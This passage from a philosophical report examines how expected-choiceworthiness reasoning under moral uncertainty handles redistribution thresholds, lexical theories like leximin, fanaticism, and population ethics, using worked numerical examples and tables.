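In all these cases the hedger starts with some belief in a threshold. In *Moral Uncertainty and Distributive Sufficiency*, Bukoski (2021) argues that MEC can produce a threshold. He considers someone who divides their credence among libertarian, sufficientarian and egalitarian views of justice. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick hold that the state may not tax some people to benefit others, even to meet basic needs. Sufficientarians want redistribution until everyone has enough, and egalitarians want it to continue beyond that point.

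Any policy on redistribution risks wronging someone. If libertarians are right, a state that taxes people to help the poor wrongs the taxpayers by coercing them. A state that does not tax for this purpose unjustly leaves people without basic necessities if libertarians are mistaken. Bukoski thinks leaving people in that condition would be a very serious wrong. He also gives weight to how hard a mistake would be to correct or compensate for.

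Extra money tends to do less for people who already have more, which is called diminishing marginal utility. So as the guaranteed minimum rises, the possible injustice of not raising it further becomes less serious, while further taxation still risks wronging taxpayers. Bukoski argues that diminishing marginal utility matters even if justice is about resources instead of well-being, because an unjust loss of resources does more harm to someone who has few of them.

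Bukoski concludes that MEC, with reasonable credences, supports a sufficiency principle with a low or moderate threshold. The state should redistribute to bring people up to the threshold, but not to benefit people above it. He compares this with Shields's view, because benefiting people above the threshold is still desirable but no longer takes priority over avoiding coercion. He thinks the argument relies less than others on controversial intuitions about distribution and helps to set the threshold non-arbitrarily.

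Bukoski's argument depends on comparing the stakes. Some arguments about moral uncertainty try to avoid this comparison by finding an option that carries no moral risk, such as not eating meat. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*, points out that such arguments almost never apply, because people who see nothing wrong with eating meat still have a self-interested reason to eat it. With redistribution, there are already moral reasons on both sides.

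### How far the argument depends on its inputs

A simple model shows how the conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose well-being is the natural logarithm of income, so that an extra £1,000 adds roughly 1/*y* to the well-being of someone with an income of *y* thousand pounds. The money comes from taxpayers so rich that losing it barely affects their well-being. Egalitarians value the transfer at 1/*y*. Sufficientarians do too if the recipient's income is below £15,000, and otherwise see no value in it. Libertarians count the tax as a wrong of 0.1, whoever receives the money.

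With equal credences, MEC favours the transfer to someone below £15,000 if 2/*y* is greater than 0.1, which is true for every income in that range. Above £15,000, only egalitarians favour it, and 1/*y* is less than 0.1. Redistribution should therefore bring everyone up to £15,000 and then stop. Changing one assumption at a time gives different results:

| Change to the model | Guaranteed minimum |
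|---|---|
| None | £15,000 |
| 50% credence in libertarianism, 25% in each other view | £10,000 |
| 10% credence in libertarianism, 45% in each other view | £45,000 |
| Libertarian wrong of 0.4 | £5,000 |
| Libertarian wrong of 0.01 | £100,000 |
| No credence in sufficientarianism, 50% in each other view | £10,000 |

Bukoski accepts that people with different credences will favour different thresholds, and thinks this leaves room for compromise. The exchange rate is a bigger problem. Libertarians object to coercion rather than a loss of well-being, so there is no obvious unit for comparing the two wrongs. Bukoski's point about compensation is a good reason to think taxing a rich person is less serious than letting someone starve. But it does not establish whether the libertarian wrong is closer to 0.01 or 0.4, and the minimum is 20 times higher in the first case. If libertarians regard the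 ban on redistribution as absolute, no finite number represents their view.

The case for having some minimum is much stronger than the case for any particular level. In the model, the value of helping someone grows without limit as their income approaches zero, so it eventually outweighs any finite libertarian wrong. This result depends on diminishing marginal utility. If an extra £1,000 were worth the same at every income, the egalitarian view would set no limit. Depending on the size of that constant benefit, MEC would recommend no redistribution, redistribution up to the sufficientarian's own threshold, or redistribution without a stopping point.

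The last row of the table shows that someone with no credence in sufficientarianism still ends up favouring a guaranteed minimum, which is surprising for an argument in favour of sufficiency. This happens because the benefits that egalitarians value diminish, while the wrong that libertarians see does not. Credence in sufficientarianism affects only the level of the minimum.

Bukoski's three views do not include utilitarianism or prioritarianism, whose adherents would value the transfer at every income in the model. If we add both, give all five theories equal credence, and assume that prioritarians value the transfer at least as much as utilitarians do, the minimum rises to at least £30,000. This is partly because the credence in libertarianism falls from a third to 20 per cent. If we keep it at a third, divide the rest equally among the other four theories, and assume that prioritarians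 value the transfer exactly as much as utilitarians do, the minimum is £15,000 again. The credence in libertarianism therefore matters more than the number of rival theories we include.

For someone who is unsure only between the four families of theory in this report, uncertainty about how much is enough is a reason to care less about each further benefit as people become better off, but not a reason in principle to stop at a guaranteed minimum. None of these theories treats taxation as a wrong in itself, so there is no fixed moral objection to taxation that could outweigh the declining value of helping people. There may still be practical reasons to stop at some point, for example because high taxes reduce total income.

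## Can a theory that gives absolute priority be weighed at all?

In most of the hedges so far, a large enough gain to people who are better off could outweigh a small loss to someone worse off. Leximin and strict sufficientarianism can rule this out, however large the gain. Philosophers call such theories lexical because they rank options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

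### Two lexical theories

Leximin compares distributions by their second worst off only if the worst off are at the same level in each. Asheim and Zuber trace the rule to Amartya Sen, who suggested it in 1970 as a more sensitive form of maximin, which compares only the worst off.

Strict sufficientarianism gives each outcome two scores. For the primary score, we lower everyone above the threshold to the threshold, apply a concave function g to each level and add up the results. For the secondary score, we raise everyone below the threshold to the threshold and add up the levels as they stand. The secondary score matters only if the primary scores are equal. With g as the square root and a threshold of 49, the three-person example looks like this:

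| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, worst off first | 4, 64, 100 | 36, 49, 64 | 36, 36, 36 |
| Primary score | 16 | **20** | 18 |
| Secondary score | **213** | 162 | 147 |

Both theories rank B first, C second and A last.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that shows how extreme leximin is. Darsh and a group of other people have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets occasional tension headaches. We can use a pill either to keep his headaches from getting slightly worse or to cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin favours helping Darsh, even if thousands of people could be cured, because he is slightly worse off than the others. Strict sufficientarianism favours helping him only if he is below the threshold and the others are already above it. If they are all below it, a large enough benefit to the others can outweigh the benefit to him.

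### Why one number is not enough

Leximin and strict sufficientarianism both violate continuity. Leximin ranks B above C because the worst off are at 36 in both and the second worst off is better off in B. If we lower everyone in B by a millionth of a unit, the worst-off person in B falls below 36 and leximin ranks C above B. For strict sufficientarianism, we can compare B with a version of it in which the two better-off people are at 64 and 100. The two distributions have equal primary scores, so the one with the larger total ranks higher. If we lower everyone in that distribution by a millionth of a unit, it ranks below the other.

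A theory can violate continuity and still have a usable score. The headcount rule does, since a tiny loss can take someone below the threshold, but the number of people with enough is an ordinary number. The difficulty with leximin goes deeper. As noted earlier, no numerical score represents it, so MEC cannot average it with other theories. An example with two people shows why:

1. Suppose a single number did represent leximin. For every level *x*, the outcome (*x*, *x* + 2) would need a higher number than (*x*, *x* + 1), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
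2. If *y* is higher than *x*, both outcomes that have *y* as the lowest level beat both outcomes that have *x*. The gaps for different levels therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level would have a fraction of its own.
4. But levels of well-being form a continuum, which has more points than there are fractions. So no such number exists.

The same argument works for strict sufficientarianism if we keep one person below the threshold and vary the level of another above it.

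### Ever steeper prioritarians

We could try to approximate leximin with an Atkinson prioritarian whose parameter γ is very high, but no value of γ reproduces leximin in every case. Suppose we must choose between the pill, without which Darsh would fall from 36 to 35.9, and a cure that would raise each of the others from 37 to 60. The prioritarian agrees with leximin in choosing the pill only if γ is above about 250 when the group has a thousand people, and above about 470 when it has a million.

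Much lower values already cause trouble in a hedge. If we match the prioritarian theory with utilitarianism at level *m*, a benefit at level *w* has a prioritarian weight of

(*m* / *w*)^γ

The table shows how this affects a hedger choosing between A and B. Matching at 36 gives a benefit at level 4 a weight of 9^γ, and matching at 4 gives a benefit at level 36 a weight of 1 / 9^γ.

| γ | Weight at level 4, matched at 36 | Credence in prioritarianism needed for B, matched at 36 | Credence needed for B, matched at 4 |
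|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 6.5% | 85% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | about 1 in 80 million | 98% |

At γ = 10, someone who matches at 36 chooses B even if they are 99.9999 per cent confident in utilitarianism. Someone who matches at 4 is considering the same prioritarian ranking, but chooses B only if they are almost certain of prioritarianism, because on their scale the third person's rise from 4 to 36 counts for less than half a utilitarian unit.

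As γ grows without limit, the weight of a benefit goes to infinity below the matching level *m* and to zero above it. A hedger with some credence in each theory then ranks outcomes by applying leximin to everyone's well-being, counted only up to *m*, and breaks ties by total well-being. Neither theory contains a threshold, but this ranking is a form of strict sufficientarianism with *m* as its threshold, so choosing where to match the theories now means choosing how much is enough.

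### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a result fanatical when a theory determines the choice despite a tiny credence. Lexical theories are the clearest source of the problem, but any theory can cause it if its stakes are large enough. Suppose someone has a credence of one in a million in the square-root prioritarian theory and is otherwise a utilitarian. The largest utilitarian difference between A, B and C is 60 and the smallest prioritarian difference is 1, so the prioritarian theory determines the whole ranking at any exchange rate above 60 million.

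*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines a method as fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories whose combined credence is no higher than that level and which then determine the ranking. Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is fanatical at every level above zero.

One response is to accept this, as Ross, who first raised the problem for moral uncertainty, was willing to do. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) defends a similar position on uncertain outcomes, where a tiny chance of trillions of happy lives can outweigh saving one life for certain. If the stakes really are very high according to a theory, a low credence in it may be a poor reason to disregard it. But a person who accepts fanaticism has to follow leximin on whether to treat Darsh's headaches, even while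 thinking leximin almost certainly false.

Ross also suggested giving such theories no credence, or only an infinitesimal one. MacAskill and colleagues reply that giving a theory zero credence means being certain that no evidence could change your mind about it. Yet you would surely take an absolutist theory more seriously if all your intellectual peers came to believe it after long reflection.

### Infinite stakes on both sides

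Accepting fanaticism gives no guidance when two lexical theories disagree. Suppose a strict sufficientarian is unsure whether the threshold is 30 or 49, and an option would raise one person from 40 to 48 and lower another from 29 to 28. If the threshold is 30, the option is worse, because only the loss falls below the threshold and no gain above it could make up for that loss. If the threshold is 49, both changes fall below it, and the option is better because the primary score rises by 0.51.

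If we give infinite weight to anything that affects the primary score, the option is infinitely bad on one theory and infinitely good on the other. Multiplying infinity by a credence leaves it infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. MEC therefore can't evaluate the option, even if the person is 99 per cent confident that the threshold is 49. MacAskill and colleagues write that the problem "simply breaks MEC". They think it arises in every real decision, because people should have some credence in a theory on which an option is infinitely wrong and some in one on which it is infinitely right.

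We could instead subtract each option's probability of being infinitely bad from its probability of being infinitely good, and choose the option with the largest result. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that our choice would then depend only on infinite-stakes theories whenever they favour one option over another. He also considers surreal numbers, a number system in which half of an infinite amount is smaller than the whole and an infinite amount minus itself is zero. This restores an answer when theories conflict, but any ordinary fraction of an infinite amount is still larger than every finite amount.

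### Scores in two parts

A natural way to avoid infinities is to keep a lexical theory's two scores separate. We calculate the expected primary score of each option and use the expected secondary score only to break ties. In the case of the two thresholds, the option changes the primary score by −0.09 on one theory and +0.51 on the other. At equal credences the average is +0.21, so the hedger takes the option. This average assumes that a unit of primary score matters equally on both theories, so the method still needs an exchange rate between them.

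It also needs a place for theories that have only one score. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism and has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If the theories agree about the importance of saving a life, utilitarian value belongs in the secondary score and Doug must not lie. If they instead agree about the importance of lying, saving lives belongs in the primary score for a utilitarian, and the absolutist treats it only as a tie-breaker.

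MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more plausible but aren't certain of it, so they think Doug should split his credence in utilitarianism between the two. With their numbers, he should lie if his credence in the version that puts utilitarian value in the primary score is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

We can do the same with A and B. Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in strict sufficientarianism with a threshold of 49, and treats a unit of total well-being in the primary score as equal to a unit of the sufficientarian's primary score. The utilitarian prefers A by 19 and the sufficientarian prefers B by 4. The hedger chooses A if at least 2.1 of the 90 percentage points go to the version of utilitarianism that puts total well-being in the primary score, and B otherwise.

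This gives a reasonable answer for Doug, but reaches it in a strange way. In our example, nearly 88 per cent of the hedger's credence may be in the other version of utilitarianism, which matters only if the primary scores tie. A small credence still decides the choice, although it now favours utilitarianism. The approach also fits badly with MacAskill and colleagues' own universal scale. As they acknowledge, Tarsney pointed out that a theory with two kinds of choiceworthiness may not fit on a scale with only one.

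### Bounding the stakes

Fanaticism would disappear if there were a limit to how much choiceworthiness any theory could assign. Baker objects that some theories have no such limit. A utilitarian thinks that another million happy people add as much value as the previous million did, so a hedger who imposed a limit would be replacing utilitarianism with a different theory.

The hedger could leave the theories unchanged but limit their own response to them, by putting each score through a function that flattens out for very large values. Baker illustrates this with a moderate theory that scores two options 10 and 5 and a fanatical theory that scores them 5 and 1,000,000. With a credence of 0.00001 in the fanatical theory, the second option has the higher expected score under MEC, about 15 to 10. If the hedger first compresses the scores so that none can exceed 100, the first option has the higher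 expected score, about 10 to 5.

The same function can nearly erase real differences in stakes. In another of Baker's examples, one theory favours an option by 100,000 and a second theory opposes it by 10,000. The function shrinks both figures to almost exactly 100, so a person with 49 per cent credence in the first theory and 51 per cent in the second follows the second. Baker adds that someone who takes uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to compress the scores. If they weigh that question by its stakes, the uncompressed method dominates, and the fanaticism returns.

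### Ignoring small credences and extreme scores

Another way to limit fanaticism is to ignore any theory with a credence below some cut-off, such as 1 per cent. Like My Favourite Theory, this rule depends on how finely we divide the theories. Someone with 5 per cent credence in steep prioritarianism, spread evenly over ten values of γ, would ignore all ten. The rule can also make us ignore a reason that no other theory opposes. In the earlier choice between giving two people 4 and 100 or 52 each, someone with 99.5 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.5 per cent in leximin would be indifferent, although leximin favours 52 each and utilitarianism does not oppose it.

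Baker notes similar problems for rules that ignore small probabilities in general. Such a rule treats a gamble that will almost certainly win a penny but has a tiny chance of doom as if it were a guaranteed penny.

Szabo and colleagues borrow two remedies from statistics for the sensitivity of averages to outliers. To calculate a trimmed mean, we sort the theories by the score they give an option, remove theories holding up to a fixed share of the total credence from each end, and average the remaining scores. To apply the highest median, we choose the option whose middle score, weighted by credence, is highest.

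Suppose we trim up to 10 per cent from each end, and the hedger is unsure between utilitarianism and the prioritarian theory with γ = 10, matched at 36. If their credence in prioritarianism is 10 per cent or less, we remove it and the hedger chooses A. If it is 11 per cent, we remove nothing, and the hedger chooses B because of the prioritarian preference for it, which is worth about 1.5 billion units. Szabo and colleagues prove that, in general, a trimmed mean resists fanaticism from a group of theories if and only if their combined credence is no more than the trimmed share.

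The highest median is not fanatical at any level below one half. But any theory with more than half the credence always decides the choice, no matter how much is at stake according to the others, so with only two theories the method usually amounts to My Favourite Theory. Szabo and colleagues accept that resisting fanaticism means losing sensitivity to stakes, and suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise.

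Both methods also need more comparability than MEC does. To sort the theories' scores, we have to know how their zero points compare, as well as their units. Suppose someone divides their credence equally between utilitarianism, square-root prioritarianism and maximin, and scores each outcome by multiplying its equally distributed equivalent by the number of people.

| | A | B | C | Choice by median |
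|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 168 | 149 | 108 | |
| Prioritarian | 133.3 | 147 | 108 | |
| Maximin | 12 | 108 | 108 | |
| Median | 133.3 | **147** | 108 | B |
| Median if we add 50 to every prioritarian score | **168** | 149 | 108 | A |

Adding 50 to all of one theory's scores doesn't change what the theory implies about the options. It would never affect the choice under MEC, but here it switches the choice from B to A.

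### Treating the theory as a bare ranking

MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that absolutist theories may rank options without measuring how choiceworthy they are. Leximin would then rank B above C and C above A, but there would be no fact about how much better each is than the next. A method that works with rankings, such as the Borda rule, could give leximin limited influence.

This avoids both infinities and arbitrary steepness, and it fits leximin quite well, since leximin only compares levels. But a bare ranking cannot distinguish the case of Darsh's headaches from one in which the worst-off person would die. Leximin opposes the alternative in both, and if there are only two options, it would have the same influence in each. Most people attracted to leximin probably care much more about the second case.

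The hedger also has to combine a ranking with theories that do have meaningful numbers. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney considers three ways to do this. We could give the ranking numbers, reduce the other theories to rankings, or combine the theories in several stages. Tarsney finds notable drawbacks in all three. For example, reducing utilitarianism to a ranking would discard how much it prefers A to B (19 units) and B to C (41 units).

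### Using maximin instead

The maximin scores in the table above come from making prioritarianism steeper. As γ grows, the prioritarian equally distributed equivalent approaches the level of the worst-off person, which gives A, B and C the values 12, 108 and 108. These are finite, so MEC can average them with other theories' scores. When credence is split between maximin and utilitarianism, MEC recommends B over A if the credence in maximin is above about 16.5 per cent, and A over B if it is below.

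But this works because maximin is a different theory from leximin. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) shows that continuity, which leximin lacks, is one of four conditions that together single out maximin. Maximin is indifferent between B and C, which violates the Pareto principle. Because maximin ignores a gain to one person if an unaffected person is worse off, it also violates separability, which leximin satisfies.

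Some credence in utilitarianism is enough to make the hedger prefer B to C, but in other cases it overrides what a believer in leximin cares about. Suppose one option leaves three people at 36, 50 and 50, and another leaves them at 36, 40 and 100. Leximin favours the first because the second worst off is at 50 instead of 40. But if the hedger uses maximin to represent leximin, the two options tie, because the worst off is at 36 in both. The hedger then chooses the second option for its higher total, 176 against 136, even if they are 99 per cent confident in leximin.

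We could give the second worst off some weight too, but any finite weights allow trade-offs that leximin forbids. At equal credences, the hedger who uses maximin counts a unit for the worst-off person 4 times as much as a unit for either of the others. A gain of 5 units to one of the others therefore outweighs a loss of 1 unit to the worst off, provided the order of the three stays the same. This may fairly represent the view of someone who believes only that the worst off should come first when a lot is at stake for them, but someone who believes that they should come first even in the headache case would have to reject it.

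## Does the size of the population change which theory prevails?

An exchange rate that balances two theories in a choice affecting three people may not balance them when the choice affects three million. Suppose we replace each person in the three-person example with *m* people at the same level. The utilitarian then prefers A to B by 19*m*, the square-root prioritarian prefers B by *m*, and the total shortfall is lower in B by 32*m*. These differences all grow at the same rate, so someone hedging between any of these theories makes the same choice at every *m*. If one of the theories is egalitarian, the choice may change with *m*, because some measures of inequality grow faster than the population and others do not grow at all.

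### How fast inequality grows

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people divided by twice the average level. It is 0.381 in A and 0.125 in B, and copying everyone leaves both figures unchanged. The sum of the gaps between every pair of people is 192*m*² in A and 56*m*² in B, because each gap between two of the original people becomes *m*² gaps of the same size. Dividing that sum by the number of people gives 64*m* in A and about 18.7*m* in B.

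Suppose a hedger has equal credence in utilitarianism and in a theory on which only inequality matters. Hardly anyone holds the second theory, but it isolates the effect. Suppose also that the difference in Gini between A and B counts as 38 utilitarian units, or that the difference in summed gaps counts as 9.5 units when *m* is 1.

| *m* | Utilitarian preference for A | Preference for B (Gini) | Preference for B (summed gaps) |
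|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 38 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 | 57 | 38 | 85.5 |
| 10 | 190 | 38 | 950 |

With the Gini coefficient, the hedger chooses B for the original three people, is indifferent at *m* = 2 and chooses A for any larger *m*. With summed gaps, the hedger chooses A for the original three people and B once *m* is large enough. A national government that used the same exchange rate as a village council could therefore reach the opposite decision, even if the nation and the village had the same proportion of people at each level.

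This can happen without MEC. A pluralist who subtracts the same Gini penalty from total well-being, whatever the population size, prefers B by 38 − 19*m*, and so switches to A after *m* = 2 without being uncertain about anything. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish the degree of inequality, which plausibly depends only on the proportion of people at each level, from its badness, which may also depend on how many people there are. They describe one kind of egalitarian theory that subtracts a penalty proportional to population size from total well-being, and another that subtracts a penalty independent of population size from average well-being. Copying everyone does not change the ranking on either theory. The pluralist combines the first theory's total well-being with the second theory's fixed penalty.

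Formula E is of the first kind because it divides the summed gaps by the number of people, so our earlier choices between A, B and C would be the same for three million people in the same proportions. But someone who hedges between utilitarianism and the second kind of egalitarian theory still faces the problem shown in the Gini column, because only the utilitarian stakes grow with the population.

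### Average and total utilitarianism

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in the dispute between total and average utilitarians, which is not about inequality. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by total well-being, while average utilitarians rank them by average well-being. The two views agree if the same people exist whatever we do, so we have not needed to distinguish them until now. They can disagree when an option changes how many people there are.

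MacAskill and colleagues quote a case from Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* in which a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the average is *a*, the total rises by 6 billion × *a* and the average falls by *a* / 2. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, MEC recommends the policy to anyone whose credence in total utilitarianism is above about 1 in 12 billion. Hedden finds this crazy. He adds that changing the exchange rate would not help, because average utilitarianism would then swamp total utilitarianism for small increases in population, and total utilitarianism would still swamp it for large ones.

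It may be more sensible to choose a population size at which a benefit to one person matters equally on both views. If that size is *n*, a unit of average happiness counts as *n* units of total happiness. At equal credences, MEC then recommends Hedden's policy if *n* is below 12 billion and rejects it if *n* is above. Matching the theories at the present population of 6 billion therefore favours the policy, while matching them at the resulting 24 billion counts against it.

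MacAskill and colleagues call it partisan to choose a population size at which to treat total and average utilitarianism as having equal stakes. Total utilitarianism decides almost every real question about population if the stakes are set equal in a world where only the decision-maker exists, while average utilitarianism does if they are set equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. They think any size in between would be arbitrary. Their defence of giving high-stakes theories more influence, described earlier, works when we have a reason for comparing the stakes in a particular way, but here we have none.

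### What an extra person adds

Prioritarians must also specify where g equals zero if the population can vary. When the population is fixed, adding a constant to g raises every option's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. When it varies, an extra person at level *w* adds g(*w*) to the score, so adding that person makes the outcome better only if g(*w*) is positive. The level of well-being at which g equals zero need not be the zero of well-being itself.

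If g is the square root, anyone with positive well-being improves the outcome. But if g is −1/*w*, every term in the sum is negative, so adding a person makes the outcome worse even if that person is at 1,000 and everyone else is at 100. The Kolm–Pollak functions have the same implication. Nobody adopts these functions because they object to new people, and prioritarians can remove the implication without affecting fixed-population choices. They choose a critical level *c*, at which an extra life is neutral, and score each person as

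g(*w*) − g(*c*)

A critical-level utilitarian does the same with *w* − *c*, and total utilitarianism is the special case where *c* is 0.

Total utilitarianism leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. A positive critical level avoids this but, as Tarsney and Thomas point out, it implies that for any population in which everyone's life is worse than nothing, there is an even worse one in which everyone's life is worth living.

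If someone hedges between critical-level utilitarian theories, their effective critical level is the average of the theories' levels, weighted by credence. Equal credence in levels of 0 and 25 gives 12.5. If the second theory is instead a square-root prioritarian one with a critical level of 25, the effective level depends on the exchange rate *k*. An extra life is then neutral at about 17.2 if *k* is 20, and at about 8.4 if *k* is 4. Applying MEC therefore requires each theory's critical level as well as *k*.

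The total-shortfall formula has the harsh implication that adding a person can never improve an outcome. With a threshold of 49, a new person at 48 adds a unit of shortfall and makes the outcome worse, while a new person at 49 or 1,000 makes no difference. A sufficientarian could instead add up everyone's well-being, ignoring any part of it above the threshold. This ranks fixed populations the same way, but the new person at 48 now adds 48 to the score, and fifty people at level 1 score 50 while one person at 100 scores only 49. The idea that people should have enough does not determine which formula to prefer.

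Someone might have equal credence in total utilitarianism and total shortfall, and give a unit of well-being the same weight as a unit of shortfall. For them, the expected value of adding a person with well-being *w* below 49 is proportional to *w* − (49 − *w*), which is positive when *w* is above 24.5. If a unit of shortfall counts four times as much as a unit of well-being, the break-even level rises to 39.2.

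### Which theories prevail as numbers grow

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, study what MEC recommends as the number of people increases. They consider only theories about which outcomes are better, and assume that each theory gives a complete ranking with meaningful differences in value. They also assume that there is an exchange rate between the theories that does not change with population size.

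Besides total and average utilitarianism, their list includes views on which each extra person adds less value than the one before, up to a limit. It also includes person-affecting views, which count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. They test these theories in three scenarios.

Suppose everyone alive has a welfare level of 80, and a new person could be added with a life worth living at 20. The hedger matches average and total utilitarianism at a population of 1,000, so one unit of average welfare counts as 1,000 units of total welfare. Adding the person raises the total by 20, whatever the number of existing people, *N*. It lowers the average by 60 / (*N* + 1), which counts as 60,000 / (*N* + 1) units of total welfare. At equal credences, the hedger opposes the addition if fewer than 2,999 people already exist and favours it if more do. With only 1 per cent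 credence in total utilitarianism, the switch comes at about 297,000 people. This reverses a common intuition that such additions are good in a small population and bad in a large one.

Suppose an action would make present people slightly better off but might prevent all future generations from existing. As the possible future population grows, the total view's objection to the action grows without limit, while the case for it on the other theories stays bounded.

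Present people could accept a lower quality of life so that many more people will live on other planets. As the number of settlers grows, more is at stake on the total view, while the strength of the opposing theories' objections has a fixed limit.

In each scenario the total view eventually determines the choice if the hedger gives it any credence above zero. If the hedger also gives credence to positive critical levels, the effective critical-level view prevails instead, and on that view a larger population can be worse if the new lives would be mediocre.

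Greaves and Ord say that their results also hold for prioritarian versions of these theories. A theory can avoid being outweighed by the total view only if its opposition keeps growing as numbers grow. They doubt that any plausible theory apart from the critical-level views meets this condition, but some theories of distribution do. If the settlers are unequal, the objection of an egalitarian who adds up every gap grows with the square of their number. Total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of settlers below the threshold. At equal credences and with equal units, settlers at level 20 each add 20 units of well-being and 29 units of shortfall, so the hedger opposes settlement on any scale.

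Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a person-affecting view to see whether real populations are large enough for the result to matter. They assume a unit of well-being for an existing person has the same value on both views. Suppose humanity will last a million years if it avoids imminent extinction, with 7 billion new people each century, and present people can reduce the risk of that extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being. The total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it, so a credence of about 1 per cent in the total view is enough to favour the sacrifice. In their example of settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million. If a rule instead gives every theory equal influence, the total view prevails only under some versions of the rule and in more complicated circumstances.

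### Is this an objection to MEC?

Greaves and Ord do not think it would be unreasonable to reject the method because of these results. They accept that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is good should not control what we do. They also discuss a version of Pascal's Mugging, adapted from a paper by Nick Bostrom, in which an unarmed man promises any finite reward you name in exchange for your wallet. Under expected utility theory, it seems you should hand it over as long as you give his promise some probability and name a large enough reward.

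Greaves and Ord think the three scenarios are more like insuring a house, which is sensible even though a claim is unlikely, than like Pascal's mugging. They argue that an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 per cent credence in total or critical-level views, and that MEC overrides only fairly mild preferences in these scenarios. They are less comfortable that, for any excellent world, MEC prefers some enormous population of people barely above the effective critical level, even if the hedger's credence in total and critical-level views is arbitrarily small. They compare this with the mugging and think it may justify a limited change to MEC for extreme cases.

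We find the comparison with insurance convincing for the person-affecting view, where both theories agree about the value of helping someone who already exists. It is less convincing for average utilitarianism. An insurer can estimate what a house is worth, but nobody has a comparable way to decide whether average and total utilitarianism assign the same value to helping someone when the population is a thousand or when it is a trillion.

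### When most people are unaffected

The arguments so far concern how much influence each theory has, but Tarsney and Thomas show that a large population can also change what the theories recommend. They consider a background population, which is the same whichever option we choose, and prove that as it grows, many theories that violate separability come to rank the options as separable theories do.

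For an egalitarian who uses formula E, the reason is easy to see. Raising someone by one unit widens the gap with everyone below and narrows the gap with everyone above. If *F* is the share of people who are worse off than the recipient, a small benefit in a large population has a weight of about

1 + λ(1 − 2*F*)

In a group of three, *F* depends heavily on what happens to the other two. If the population also includes millions of unaffected people, they determine what share of it is below any given level. A benefit's weight then depends only on the recipient's own level and falls as that level rises, as in prioritarianism.

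We can check this with Able, Baker and Rick. The egalitarian with λ = 0.75 preferred 54 and 90 for Able and Baker to 50 and 100 when Rick was at 70, but not when he was at 10. If we add a million unaffected people spread evenly between 0 and 100, the egalitarian prefers 54 and 90 by about 0.6 wherever Rick is. Parfit's complaint about ancient Egypt is also much weaker. The egalitarian still needs to know roughly how well off everyone has been, but the details of one civilization hardly change the weights.

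The limiting theory is prioritarian only if the egalitarian theory satisfies the Pareto principle, which in a large population requires λ to be at most 1. With λ = 3, as in the three-person example, the weights run from 4 for the worst off to −2 for the best off, so benefits to roughly the best-off third of people count as bad.

Average utilitarians come to agree with a critical-level view. Adding a person at level *w* to *n* people with an average of *c* changes the average by

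(*w* − *c*) / (*n* + 1)

so the addition is good if *w* is above *c*. An egalitarian who ranks populations by their equally distributed equivalent becomes a prioritarian whose critical level is the background's equally distributed equivalent. The background thus supplies the critical level that prioritarians otherwise have to choose for themselves.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that real backgrounds are very large. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive now, but they estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Even when animals are weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total is about 10¹³. To illustrate the effect, they suppose that the present and near-future population is 10 billion people at well-being level 1, and that the background's average level is 0. Another 10¹⁷ people at level 2 will exist later unless a catastrophe occurs,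 which has a probability of one half. The table shows how much well-being each of the 10 billion should give up, according to average utilitarianism, to lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion.

| Background population | Sacrifice per person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

The critical-level view gives 0.02 in every row.

An average utilitarian could try to avoid this by counting only lives that our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who follow this rule can work against each other. Suppose Ana must create either one person at 0, who will die before Ben makes his choice, or one at −1, who will still be alive then. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ana creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, which gives an average of 3 from Ana's point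 of view. If she creates the person at −1, Ben counts that life and creates the three people at 5, because this gives the higher average, 3.5. So Ana creates the person at −1, although a life at 0 followed by three at 5 would have been better by both their standards.

For a hedger, a large background population can make some disagreements smaller. Someone unsure between formula E and prioritarianism is left unsure only about how much priority to give at each level and, if population size varies, about the critical level. Someone unsure between total and average utilitarianism is left unsure whether the critical level is 0 or the background average. Tarsney and Thomas think that average is probably close to 0 if the background consists mainly of small animals with short lives, in which case the two theories nearly agree. The average could be anything if the background is mainly advanced civilizations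 elsewhere in the universe.

Formula E still differs from utilitarianism when the population is fixed. With λ = 0.75 and the background spread evenly from 0 to 100, it gives a benefit at level 4 a weight of about 1.7, while utilitarianism gives it 1. Unlike the square-root theory, formula E gives a weight of exactly 1 to a benefit for a person at the median of the background, so it matches utilitarianism at that level if the two theories value total well-being equally. A prioritarian who has never accepted formula E has no reason to adopt this rate.

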